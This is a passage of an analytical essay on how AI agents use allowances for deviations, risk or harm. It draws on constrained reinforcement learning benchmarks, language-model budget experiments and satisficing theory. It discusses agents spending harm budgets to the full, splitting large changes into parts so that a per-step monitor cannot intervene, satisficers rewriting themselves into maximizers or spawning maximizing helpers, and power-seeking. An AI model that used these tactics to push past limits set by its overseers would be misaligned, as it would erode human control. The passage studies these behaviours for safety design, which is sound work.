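The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the chances of failure at each step, so keeping that sum within $\delta$ guarantees the overall limit. The algorithm first divides $\delta$ equally among the steps and finds the best route. At steps where the route stays further from danger than it has to, the algorithm takes away part of the unused risk. It divides this among the steps where the limit is binding, then plans again. After each round, the allowed risks still add up to $\delta$ and the route is no worse than before.

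Suppose a limit of 4% is split evenly over four steps, so that each starts with 1%. Three of them use only 0.2% each, and the fourth uses its full 1%, so the actual risk totals 1.6%. If the first three steps never need more, the algorithm gradually moves their unused 2.4% to the fourth, which ends with 3.4%. The vehicle's actual risk has then risen from 1.6% to 4%, although the limit was 4% throughout.

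Ono and Williams tested risk allocation in simulation on an underwater vehicle that maps the seafloor and does better the lower it travels. The limit on the chance of a crash was 5%. An older, very conservative method produced a route with an average height of 99.3 meters and a crash risk below 0.001%. Risk allocation lowered the average height to 55.2 meters, with a crash risk of 3.7%, and concentrated much of the risk at critical points such as the top of an underwater mountain. *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a follow-up paper, reports an average failure rate of 3.78% over 237 random problems with the same 5% limit. The algorithm assigns the full 5%, but the actual risk is lower because adding up the separate risks somewhat overstates the risk of the whole trip.

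They also show that allowing more risk at any step never makes the best plan worse by the planner's own measure. If no step is at its limit, the plan is already optimal and the algorithm stops with some risk left over, just as an executor stops below a cap that isn't binding. Otherwise, unused risk is a sign that the planner could do better. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) describes good solutions as those whose true risk is close to their assigned risk.

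None of this is a mistake by the engineers, because the vehicle's operator chose 5% as an acceptable risk for every mission, the count measures the harm itself, and the operator wants a lower route. Ono and Williams prefer a limit to a penalty because it is hard to say how much scientific discovery would justify losing a vehicle. A manager who allows 20 changes as a margin for bad days is in a different situation, because the same algorithm would move spare changes from some jobs or steps to wherever they saved the most time. These could also be the most delicate places, such as the final switch to the new database.

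### Resets and limits on single steps

The manager might instead renew the allowance at each checkpoint. If the migration has four stages and the executor gets 20 changes for each, it may make 80 changes in all, although the approval form says 20. A reset also gives each stage its own last step, where the value of keeping a unit falls to zero. In a six-step version of the earlier example, the effect looks like this:

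| Rule | Most changes possible | Average gain | Changes gaining under 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units for all six steps | 2 | 14.8 | 0.15 |
| 1 unit for each half | 2 | 13.9 | 0.25 |
| 2 units, renewed halfway | 4 | 23.9 | 0.90 |

The first two rules allow the same total, but splitting it makes wasteful changes more common because units left over from the first half can't be saved for something better in the second. Under the third rule, which renews both units halfway, such changes are six times as common as under the first. The third rule still has the best net result if each change does harm of 4, with 7.9 against 6.8 for the first rule, but if the harm is 5, the first rule is better, by 4.8 to 3.9.

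A reset makes most sense when someone reviews the work at the checkpoint and in effect approves a new plan. Otherwise the reset only raises the limit. The executor should not be able to set the number of checkpoints, since it could get a larger allowance by dividing the job into more stages. A reviewer should compare each stage with the original plan as well as with the previous checkpoint. After three stages, the database may be 60 changes away from what the manager first approved, even though no single stage added more than 20.

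Within one stage, a limit on the total does not control how large any single deviation is. Suppose the executor has three units and three steps, and may use any number of units at a step. The gain per unit is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so using three units at once gains three times as much as using one. The executor does best by using all three units at the first step where the gain per unit exceeds that step's threshold, which is 6.25 at the first step, 5 at the second and 0 at the third. It therefore always makes a single deviation of size three, and gains 20.9 on average.

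Suppose an agent has a total allowance of three units. With a limit of one unit per step, it makes three deviations of size one and gains 15. Without that limit, it makes a single deviation of size three. It uses its whole allowance either way, but if harm grows with the square of a deviation's size, the single large deviation does 9 units of harm and the three small ones do 3 in total.

A per-step limit also gives other people time to react. An executor with 20 units that can use at most five per step needs at least four steps to use them all, so a monitor that checks after every step can intervene when only five have been used. If nobody checks between steps, the executor can split a large change into four parts and achieve nearly as much. A limit on the total is still necessary, because 50 steps of five units add up to 250, and small departures can compound into a large one.

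Per-step limits can also prevent useful work. Kitamura and colleagues point out that a drone can safely draw a lot of power for a moment, as long as it doesn't drain its battery. In the migration, a limit of five changes per step would rule out a necessary repair that takes seven changes at once. The manager could let the executor ask for an exception, but the executor should not be able to raise the limit on its own by giving up allowance at other steps. Ono and Williams's planner does this with its per-step risks, so only the limit on the whole trip constrains the vehicle.

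## What trained agents do with the allowance they are given

The executor in the calculations so far always finds its best plan. A trained agent learns from a limited number of attempts and may find a much worse one, so it takes experiments to find out how much of an allowance it will use. Most of the experiments here limit either the harm that simulated robots and game characters do or the effort language models put into a task.

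### How training turns a limit into a target

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries a task many times, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. To study safety, researchers add a second signal, *cost*, which might count collisions or injured bystanders. The agent should maximize its average reward $R$ while keeping its average cost $C$ at or below a limit $d$.

A common approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which replaces the limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost and keeps adjusting that penalty. Training first improves the agent's score on $R - \lambda C$. It then measures the agent's cost and updates the penalty:

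$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C-d)\}.$$

The number $\eta > 0$ sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. These two steps repeat until neither the agent nor the penalty changes much.

In the larger migration, $x$ unplanned changes saved $60x - x^2$ minutes and the cap was 20. With a penalty of $\lambda$ minutes per change, the executor does best with $30 - \lambda/2$ changes. If $\eta = 1$ and the executor finds its best plan each round, training goes like this from two different starting points:

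| Round | Penalty, starting at 0 | Changes | Penalty, starting at 40 | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 22.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 21.25 | 22.5 | 18.75 |

Both runs approach 20 changes and a penalty of 20 minutes, which is the shadow price of the cap. The executor on the right starts with half its allowance unused, and each round lowers the penalty on further changes until it uses the full allowance. The penalty update depends only on how many changes the executor makes, so it is the same whether the executor is holding back or hasn't learned how to use the extra changes. On the smaller job, the penalty falls to zero and the executor stops at 15 changes, as complementary slackness predicts.

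In practice the agent learns slowly while the penalty is changing, so its cost can swing above and below the limit before settling. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) followed one agent through training on a task where it collects health items and should avoid poisonous ones. It wandered at random, then grabbed items greedily at high cost, then became cautious and restricted its movements. After that it collected more again while staying within the limit.

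### Costs that settle at the limit

HASARD is a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which agents learn from first-person images. The table compares results on the easiest level for an agent that ignores cost and one trained by a Lagrangian method that adjusts the penalty more smoothly. The limits appear to be about 50 on three tasks and 5 on the other three.

| Task | What counts as cost | Cost when ignored | Cost under the limit | Apparent limit |
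|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | carrying too much weight | 109.3 | 49.8 | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | standing on lava | 172.9 | 50.5 | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | damage from falls | 475.6 | 43.9 | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | picking up harmful items | 52.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | killing neutral characters | 41.1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | harming others or itself | 14.3 | 5.3 | 5 |

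Across all three difficulty levels, the second agent's cost was within about 5% of the apparent limit in 16 of 18 cases. Collateral Damage is the task most like an allowance for side effects. The agent stands still with a rocket launcher and earns reward for hitting hostile targets while neutral characters wander nearby. With a limit of five neutral deaths per one-minute episode, the agent caused five, compared with 41 without the limit.

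The agents could have achieved the same results with less harm. Every cost in HASARD is avoidable by design, and a human player often did better at a lower cost. On the middle level of Armament Burden, where the task is to carry weapons back to a base, the human earned 16.9 at a cost of 31.5, while the agent earned 5.5 at a cost of 50.3. The human had more controls available, but also dropped very heavy weapons far from the base, a strategy that no trained agent discovered.

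In Precipice Plunge, where the agent must reach the bottom of a cave, the agent under the limit seems to have gained almost nothing from the fall damage it took. It earned a reward of 231.5 with damage of 43.9. Tomilin and colleagues also trained an agent with no limit and a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, which earned 237.7 with damage of 0.7. The limited agent looks like the indifferent executor, because its penalty falls toward zero once its cost stays below the limit. The same fixed penalty of 1 was far too low in Collateral Damage, where the agent killed 24 neutral characters. In Remedy Rush, a penalty of 2 was so high that the agent earned no reward.

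These tasks probably overstate how often an agent would use up a manager's allowance of 20 changes. HASARD's designers chose the default limits to be a substantial challenge, so on most tasks an agent that ignored them would exceed them by a wide margin. If a manager expects four changes and allows 20, the limit may have no effect on what the agent does.

Results from simulated robots are more varied. Much of this work has used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of tasks that Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a much faster set of tasks with a default limit of 25 on average cost. Some are harder versions of Safety-Gymnasium tasks. As a check, they trained a four-legged robot on the same running task in both systems, and its cost ended up oscillating around 25 in each.

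They also trained agents with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and report that the agents adapted to each one. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it, so the shadow price fell as the limit loosened.

An agent can use nearly all its permitted cost and still achieve very little. In CRAX's Point Push task, a robot has to push a block to a goal without touching hazards. A Lagrangian agent trained without a bonus for trying varied actions earned a reward of 4.7 at a cost of 24.6. Another, trained with the usual bonus and smaller updates, had the same allowance and earned 81.2 at a cost of 24.9.

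### Restraint or failed learning

Many agents in CRAX ended well below the limit. On the easiest level, the basic Lagrangian agent's average cost was within 5% of the limit of 25 on three of the eight tasks and below 18 on the other five. Each figure is an average of ten training runs and can hide large differences between runs. On Point Push the average was 17.6, but Tomilin and colleagues got an average of 25.2 when they ran the same settings three times, so a few of the ten runs may have ended far lower than the rest.

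On two of the five tasks, the limit was too loose to matter because even an agent that ignored cost stayed under it on average. Its average cost was 20.2 in Humanoid Height, where a robot moves forward under a low ceiling, and 15.0 in Walker Pathway, where a robot steps around hazards.

Many of the very low costs occur because the agent failed to learn the task. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping certain feet off the ground. One method, FOCOPS, produced a cost of 1.6 and a reward of 0.4, because the robot barely walked and so rarely broke this rule. On the hardest level, every method that stayed within the cost limit earned a reward of 0.1 or less.

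An agent can also learn the task and leave a lot of useful allowance unused. In the second level of Point Goal, where a robot travels between goals and avoids hazards, the Lagrangian agent earned a reward of 16.7 with a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. The Lagrangian agent was safer by this measure, but nothing in its objective rewards it for staying so far below the limit, and more effective training would probably have removed the gap.

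The best example of an agent keeping its cost low without losing much reward comes from the easiest level of Spider Lift. An agent trained with a method called P3O earned a reward of 16.6 at a cost of 12.1, while an agent that ignored cost earned 16.8 at a cost of 59.5. The P3O agent had found a way of walking that left it almost nothing to gain from using the rest of its allowance. This result is desirable, but it depends on the task offering a good, harmless method and on training finding it.

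Training an agent better under the same limit can help separate restraint from failed learning. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush in HASARD, an agent trained only on that level had a reward of 6.7 and a cost of 3.9. Another agent, which had the same total training but began on the easier levels, had a reward of 18.8 and a cost of 4.9, just under the apparent limit of 5. The first agent's unused allowance was a sign that it hadn't learned the task well.

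The robot experiments gave a similar result in Walker Pathway. Agents that learned to walk without a limit before training under one used more of their allowance than agents trained under the limit from the start. Tomilin and colleagues call the latter too conservative and say they "underutilize the available safety budget", so researchers in this field often treat leftover allowance as a defect. A manager whose executor usually leaves 10 changes unused should check whether that still holds after switching to a more capable model.

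Agents given a limit of zero mostly did nothing. In a stricter version of HASARD, the first violation ends the attempt or wipes out most of the agent's progress. The Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks and often chose the action that does nothing. On the sixth, it learned to reach the bottom of a cave without being hurt, so a zero limit does not always rule out useful work. On the other five, early penalties discouraged the exploration the agent needed to learn.

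Both sets of experiments also include an agent that can see how much of its safety budget remains, which is useful for planning. In CRAX, this agent kept its cost below the limit in only a quarter of the combinations of task and level, while the basic Lagrangian agent did so in 96%. Changing one training setting could switch it between ignoring the limit and getting almost no reward. Seeing the remaining budget is evidently not enough unless training teaches the agent to use that information.

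### Search agents that stop early

Language-model agents have sometimes left most of a budget unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions that required long web searches. The model could run searches and open pages, up to the same limit for each. Software enforced the limits, but the standard agent received no running count of what it had left.

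| Limit per tool | Running count shown | Searches made | Share of search limit | Pages opened | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 7.87 | 79% | 0.60 | 10.3% |
| 30 | no | 13.77 | 46% | 1.33 | 10.5% |
| 100 | no | 14.24 | 14% | 1.36 | 12.6% |
| 10 | yes | 8.48 | 85% | 1.09 | 12.8% |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question. The agent got nearly nine in ten questions wrong, so it had plenty to gain from further work. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it believed it had a good enough answer or was stuck. So the limit did not constrain it, but only because the agent misjudged how much more it could achieve.

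The researchers then added a short notice after each tool result, showing how much of each budget the agent had used and had left. The notice ended with "Make the best use of the available resources." At the start, the agent also received advice on how to search when its budget was high or low. With a limit of 10, the agent made 8% more searches and opened 82% more pages. At larger limits, its accuracy kept rising after the standard agent's had leveled off. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent using more of its budget.

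The notice combined a fact with an instruction, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The difference could matter a lot for a deviation allowance. An executor needs a message that it has 14 changes left so that it does not run out halfway through a repair. If that message also includes an instruction to make the best use of them, the executor may treat every unused change as waste.

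Liu and colleagues also built an agent that aims to use its whole budget. After verifying an answer, it uses the rest of the budget for new attempts, then chooses among the answers. It answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 18.7% for a version that stopped at the first answer it had verified. Using the whole budget is sensible for web searches, since an unnecessary search does little harm.

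Gemini 2.5 Pro is an old model, and later agents work on a single task for much longer, so the plateau near 14 searches may be weak evidence about current agents. The effect of the notice will probably stay relevant for longer, because it suggests that a sentence or two can change how much of a budget an agent uses.

### Training language models under a stated budget

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to respond to budgets directly. They used the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model. The main tasks came from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to carry out requests in simulated phone and web apps. In a second set, BabyAI, the agent moves around a grid and handles objects.

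Each AppWorld agent had a budget for one resource, either *steps* (turns in which it sends code), calls to the apps' programming interfaces (API calls), or generated tokens. BabyAI agents had a budget for turns. The researchers set the AppWorld training budgets by measuring how much an agent trained only for success normally used. They picked six values, ranging from too small for nearly every task to enough for about 90% of tasks. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10 to 29 in training and from 4 to 36 in testing.

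This is close to the test proposed earlier for the migration executor, which was to raise the allowance while keeping the job the same. Under the budget-based rewards, agents generally used more steps and tokens when the stated budget was larger, most clearly on hard tasks. The budget had fairly little effect on API calls, which rose sharply with task difficulty. This may be because another call can add nothing once an agent has the information it needs, while extra steps and tokens give it room to check and correct its work, but the experiment does not establish this.

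An agent trained only for success saw the same running count of its budget but used about the same amount whatever the limit. The adjustment therefore came from training in which the budget affected the reward.

The rewards differ in what they pay for budget left over and what they take away for going over. Four of them work as follows, with success normally worth 1 and failure worth 0:

| Reward | Success at 50% of budget | Success at 100% | Success at 150% | Failure at 150% | Average gap |
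|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Dual | 1 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |

The last column shows what Lamb and colleagues call regret. At each budget, they subtracted the share of tasks an agent solved within the budget from the share solved under the best reward for that budget. The figures are averages of that gap, in percentage points, so lower is better.

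Of these four, only Linear-Cost gives the agent a reason to leave budget unused. Its gap is 0.42 points larger than Gate's, so penalizing every unit did not noticeably reduce success. But this comparison is uncertain because most of the results rest on a single training run per method. Across repeated runs with another reward, success at intermediate budgets varied by around 10 points, so differences of less than a point in the average gap shouldn't count for much.

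Gate-Neg generally had the highest *compliance*, the share of attempts that end within the budget without being forced to stop. It also had the largest gap of the four. Lamb and colleagues suggest that Gate-Neg's agents may hesitate near the limit and give up some successes to avoid going over. In terms of the migration, Gate-Neg raises $K$, the executor's own loss from running out of allowance, which gives the executor a reason to keep a larger buffer.

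Dual uses a form of the Lagrangian method, but it controls how often the agent exceeds the budget, with a target of 5% of attempts. One part of the penalty grows with the size of the overrun. Another part rises when overruns are more frequent than the target and falls when they are less frequent, so the penalty would fall for an agent that went over in only 2% of attempts. Training therefore pushes the agent to use the full 5% allowance for overruns, even if its typical attempt ends well inside the budget. The penalty also has a ceiling, so the method doesn't guarantee that the agent will meet the 5% target.

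The agents also economized on steps, which the budget counted. With 10 steps available, those trained with Gate, Dual and a related reward made about 1.9 API calls per step, and with 32 steps they made about 1.5 or 1.6. The prompt had advised all the agents to combine calls, but the agent trained only for success still made about one per step. Combining calls was a good way to save steps, but with a deviation allowance, the same skill could lead an executor to pack more edits into each change that the manager counts.

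These results do not show precisely how much of a budget the agents used. Lamb and colleagues plot average spending against the stated budget, but neither their paper nor its appendices report the share of the budget used for each reward. In one of their examples, an agent left some of its budget unused even though it got no reward for doing so. Given seven turns to open two doors in BabyAI, it planned to need at most five and finished in four.

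### Spending on tasks that are already failing

An agent can also exhaust an allowance because it misjudges how much work remains. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let five leading models work on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management without a budget constraint. They then replayed each attempt and asked the model at each turn how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated how much more it would need more often than it overestimated it.

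The models were also slow to recognize failure. In attempts that eventually failed, they usually still called the task feasible after using 60% of the resources, and they gave reliable warnings only in the last fifth. Stopping as soon as a model declared a task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed attempts, but it also reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, since some of those tasks would have succeeded.

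Lin and colleagues did not test a limit, but their results suggest how a migration executor might use all 20 of its allowed changes without gaining anything from most of them. If a conversion goes wrong, the executor may keep making repairs, expecting each one to be the last. A manager who sees all 20 changes used may therefore be seeing a job in trouble rather than an executor saving a few extra minutes.

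### From effort to side effects

These language-model experiments limit resources such as searches, steps and tokens. None gives an agent an approved plan and a number of permitted departures from it. In AppWorld, agents were instructed in the prompt to do exactly what the task asked and change no other data, so the stated limit on unrequested changes was in effect zero, and the budget limited only effort.

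It is hard to predict which result would carry over to unplanned changes. The executor might treat them like API calls, making only the ones a job needs and leaving the rest of the allowance unused. It might treat them more like steps and tokens if each further change saves time or makes success more likely. The simulated agents do have allowances for harm and often use them in full, but they have no approved plan to depart from, and their training pushed them toward the limit.

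Researchers could test whether agents use up their allowances by giving a language-model agent the same approved plan with different allowances for unplanned changes. Reviewers who did not know the allowance would then judge which changes the job required.

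## Agents that stop at good enough

A *satisficer* accepts any option that reaches a set level. Herbert Simon, an American economist, introduced the idea in the 1950s to describe how people and animals choose when they can't compare every option. For example, someone selling a house may take the first offer above a price decided in advance. We might expect an executor built this way to leave some of its allowance unused, since it doesn't try to do better than the set level.

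*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes satisficing as behavior that is organized around an aspiration level and changes once the agent reaches it. A satisficer's next decision therefore depends on its past gains, unlike a maximizing executor's. In the earlier example, the executor has three units of allowance and three steps, each offering a change that gains between 0 and 10. The maximizer uses all three units. An executor that accepts every change until it has gained a total of 5 uses 1.6 units on average, and one with a target of 10 uses 2.5. With the target of 10, one job in six uses all three units and still falls short. A satisficer with an ambitious target can therefore behave much like a maximizer.

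### Three meanings of "good enough"

Suppose the migration has to finish by Monday. The four necessary repairs give a 99% chance of that. Sixteen further changes are available, such as extra backup tables, and each one halves the remaining chance of failure. The number of changes depends on what "good enough" means in the executor's program:

| Rule | What the executor chooses | Changes made |
|---|---|---|
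| First acceptable plan | the first plan it finds with at least a 99% chance | 4 to 20, depending on the search |
| Bounded utility | the plan with the highest chance | 20 |
| Expected-value threshold | any plan with at least a 99% chance | 4 to 20, unspecified |

An executor that accepts the **first acceptable plan** is most like the house seller. If it starts from the approved plan and adds changes one at a time, it stops at four changes. If it starts by checking a plan that worked on a bigger job, it may stop immediately with 20 changes. A designer who wants few changes has to control the search order as well as the threshold.

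Capping the value of success does not limit how much an executor will do to make success more certain. Suppose an executor with **bounded utility** gets 1 if the job finishes on time and 0 otherwise, and maximizes its expected score. After the first four changes, the chance of failure is 1%, and $x$ further changes reduce it to $0.01 \times 2^{-x}$. With all 16 remaining changes, it falls to about one in 6.5 million. Because each change still helps a little, the shadow price never reaches zero and the executor makes all 20. If every change also has a 1% chance of breaking something that nobody notices, as assumed earlier, the last 16 raise the chance of finishing on time by less than one percentage point and the chance of unnoticed damage by about 14 points.

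With an **expected-value threshold**, a 99% chance is enough, so the executor gains nothing from the backup tables, but it has no reason to avoid them either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the options above its threshold. We can use the earlier count of tied plans to predict what such an executor will do. With as many optional changes as in that example, it will usually come close to using up its allowance.

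A threshold on expected value can also allow a gamble. Suppose the executor must transfer at least 990,000 of a million records in expectation. One plan transfers exactly 990,000 and lists the rest for repair. Another has a 99% chance of transferring every record and a 1% chance of losing them all. Both plans meet the threshold, so the executor is indifferent between them.

Setting the threshold may be fairly easy. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) compares a reward model's scores for a language model's responses with GPT-4's judgments of whether those responses are harmless. It proposes accepting responses that score above a threshold, such as −12, because higher scores may not be necessary to satisfy people. A designer who sets a threshold this way still has to decide which of the acceptable options the agent should take.

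### Do satisficers become maximizers?

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximizers. The satisficer in his example values every paperclip equally and wants an expected total of nine. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, the expected number is nine, so it stops making paperclips and doesn't keep recounting them the way an agent with bounded utility might.

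The trouble starts if the agent can rewrite itself. For any utility function $U$,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent maximizes } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{the agent satisfices } U],$$

since a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong excepts cases where other agents penalize it for being a maximizer.) Turning into a maximizer is therefore one way to reach the target. If the direct strategy is complicated and rewriting itself is simple, it is also the easier way.

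The inequality makes the change acceptable to the satisficer, but an agent whose current plan already reaches the target has no reason to rewrite itself. A commenter on the post found a case where a satisficer does have a reason. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it nine, and if it refuses those, it gets ten. A satisficer would accept the nine, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, below its target. A maximizer would refuse them, so its expected total is nine. To raise its expected total to the target, the satisficer has to become a maximizer before the toss.

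A migration can work the same way. Suppose the executor must save an average of 90 minutes per job, but on half the jobs it can't save more than 80. On the others, 12 changes save 90 minutes and 20 changes, the full allowance, save 100. An executor that stops as soon as a job reaches 90 minutes averages only 85. To average 90, it must make all 20 changes on the easier jobs. A manager who sets the target as an average may therefore create pressure to use the whole allowance, even if the executor isn't trying to exceed the target.

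Several replies depend on how "satisficer" is defined. If paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to the agent, the game show gives it no reason to change. But such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Armstrong accepted this and thought the remaining disagreement was only about words, because one kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other already is one. The two kinds do treat gambles differently. A $10^{-100}$ chance of $10^{101}$ paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, which is enough for Armstrong's satisficer, while the agent with bounded utility would much rather have nine for certain.

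Another commenter suggested that the satisficer could choose its whole strategy before the show instead of deciding move by move. It would then plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't need to rewrite itself. It would act just like a maximizer on the game show, but wherever several strategies reached the target, it could still choose among them by its existing rule. I think this is the most useful reply for the migration because it shows that a satisficer can keep its rule for choosing among acceptable plans even when the target is demanding.

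By 2015 Armstrong thought the deeper problem was undefined behavior. An agent that needs one paperclip can press a button to make one, but it can also rewrite itself into almost anything else first, as long as something still presses the button. Nothing in its goal favors just pressing the button, so a designer who wants the minimum necessary impact has to specify that separately.

This problem can arise even if an agent doesn't rewrite itself. A commenter on the 2011 post points out that a satisficer may build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and that the helper may keep going after the satisficer has enough. The migration executor could create a similar problem by handing part of the job to another agent with instructions to finish as fast as possible.

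Armstrong later described a counterexample in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*. His "doubly bounded satisficer" has a utility function $U$ and aims to keep its expected utility between two bounds, $q < r$. If it became a $U$-maximizer, it would exceed $r$ whenever it could, so it has a reason not to become one. Armstrong says the design isn't directly useful for anything. It also wouldn't do much to limit deviation. An executor that had to save between one and two hours could still make 20 changes, some speeding the job up and others slowing it down.

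### Aiming at a target value

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, aims to design working agents around targets of this kind. It calls the agent's goal an *aspiration*. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given value, and exceeding that value is no better than falling short. This is possible whenever the value lies between the lowest and highest expected totals the agent can achieve.

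An agent could hit a target on average by tossing a weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing the quantity, but the results could be disastrous. In the project's example, an agent asked to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might randomize between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

The project's algorithm instead works step by step. If $e$ is the current target, the agent picks one action that it can expect to lead to a total $e_-$ at or below $e$, and another that leads to a total $e_+$ at or above it. It then takes the higher action with probability

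$$p = \frac{e - e_-}{e_+ - e_-},$$

which makes the average come out at $e$. (If both actions lead to exactly $e$, it can take either.) After seeing the result, it rescales the target to fit the range of totals that it can still reach, and repeats the process. The researchers prove that the expected total then equals the original target, as long as the agent's model of the world is correct.

Many pairs of actions usually meet the target, whereas a maximizer typically has only one best plan. The designer can use this freedom to make the agent safer, and could do so by favoring low deviation. In the first migration example, option A took nine hours with 4 changes, B took seven hours with 12, and C took 6 hours 50 minutes with 20. Suppose the target is an average of eight hours. The executor could choose A and B equally often, which averages 8 changes, or choose A in 54% of jobs and C in the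 rest, which averages 11.4. A rule that favored low deviation would pick the mixture of A and B.

The researchers recommend ranges rather than exact targets because meeting an exact target takes an unusually precise policy, which might itself be dangerous. If any average from seven to nine hours is acceptable, the executor can always choose option A and make only 4 changes.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable totals, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each, and the agent keeps its expected totals inside that set. A manager could include deviation as one of the quantities and ask for averages of seven to nine hours and at most six changes. But the guarantee covers only averages, so the executor could meet this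 target by choosing B in a quarter of jobs and A in the rest. The manager might therefore still want a cap on each job.

Safety rules that consider only the current step can still lead to extreme actions. SatisfIA describes an agent that has a week to end up with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One rule, meant to keep the agent's target well inside the range it can still reach, makes it harvest as much as possible on the first two days. Under another rule, which favors small daily changes, the agent harvests nothing for four days and then has to rush. An executor told to keep each step's deviation low could likewise put off necessary repairs and then make them all just before the deadline.

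The researchers also advise against strictly minimizing any safety measure, because the measure may leave out something important. They would rather have the agent choose partly at random, with safer actions more likely. With a deviation allowance, the drawback is that such an executor will sometimes make unnecessary changes.

The design also requires people to write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. This rules out an agent that is a single trained network, as many language-model agents are. A firm could still use part of the idea by having a language model propose several plans, discarding any that miss the deadline, and letting ordinary software choose among the rest.

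### Satisficing and power

Turner and Tadepalli's definition of a satisficer comes from a proof that many kinds of agent tend to seek power, by which they mean keeping many options open. Their simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings. Pac-Man can die at once by running into a ghost, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible goals, and a maximizer stays alive under four of them.

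A satisficer that accepts any ending worth at least 3 chooses at random between the endings worth 10 and 5. Under two of the six goals, both of these endings are fruit, so it always survives. Under the other four, it has an even chance of dying. Averaged over all six goals, it survives two times in three, as often as the maximizer. An agent that chose among all three endings at random would also survive that often, because two of the three require staying alive.

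The general result is that if one set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of another, at least $n$ times as many versions of a goal favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. The versions come from swapping the utilities of different outcomes, as in the Pac-Man example. The result covers any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such rules include satisficing, minimizing utility, and a simple form of *quantilizing*, in which the agent picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

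The result is about how many possible goals favor keeping options open, but a manager gives a real executor one particular goal, which may well not be one of them. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build unaligned agents that seek power, and don't apply to agents whose choices can't be redirected by changing the goal in this way. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but doesn't argue that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

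Still, satisficing by itself doesn't seem to offer much protection. If an executor ignores deviation when it chooses among acceptable plans, it will tend to pick from where they are most numerous, which is often among the plans with many changes. A rule that prefers fewer changes depends on something besides expected utility, so the general result doesn't cover it.

### Tests of bounded targets

Language models might handle bounded targets well, because people can tell them when to stop. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this on two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. In one task, the model had to keep a single quantity near a target by choosing how much to consume at each step, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. Both models mostly succeeded, and they consumed nothing when the quantity was already high enough.

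With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes pushed one of them far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started adding more and more to the second quantity at step 31. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and it finished 10,978 above the target. In another run it behaved sensibly for about 40 steps and then drifted to 227 above target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions or reverting to a habit of maximizing.

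These results are weak evidence about current agents. Both models are old, and the researchers present selected failures without reporting how often they occurred. The prompt mentioned a range without penalties but ended with the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged the model to maximize. But the failures usually began after a period of good behavior, so a manager who tests an executor only on short jobs could miss them.

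*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gives a more direct example of agents using up an allowance. The agents answered questions using an information source that sometimes kept failing, and they often queried it again after judging a result useless. Some of them knew that they had a limited number of actions and that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the source kept failing, these agents typically answered on their last allowed action, whether the limit was eight or 16. With the higher limit, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source but got no more answers right.

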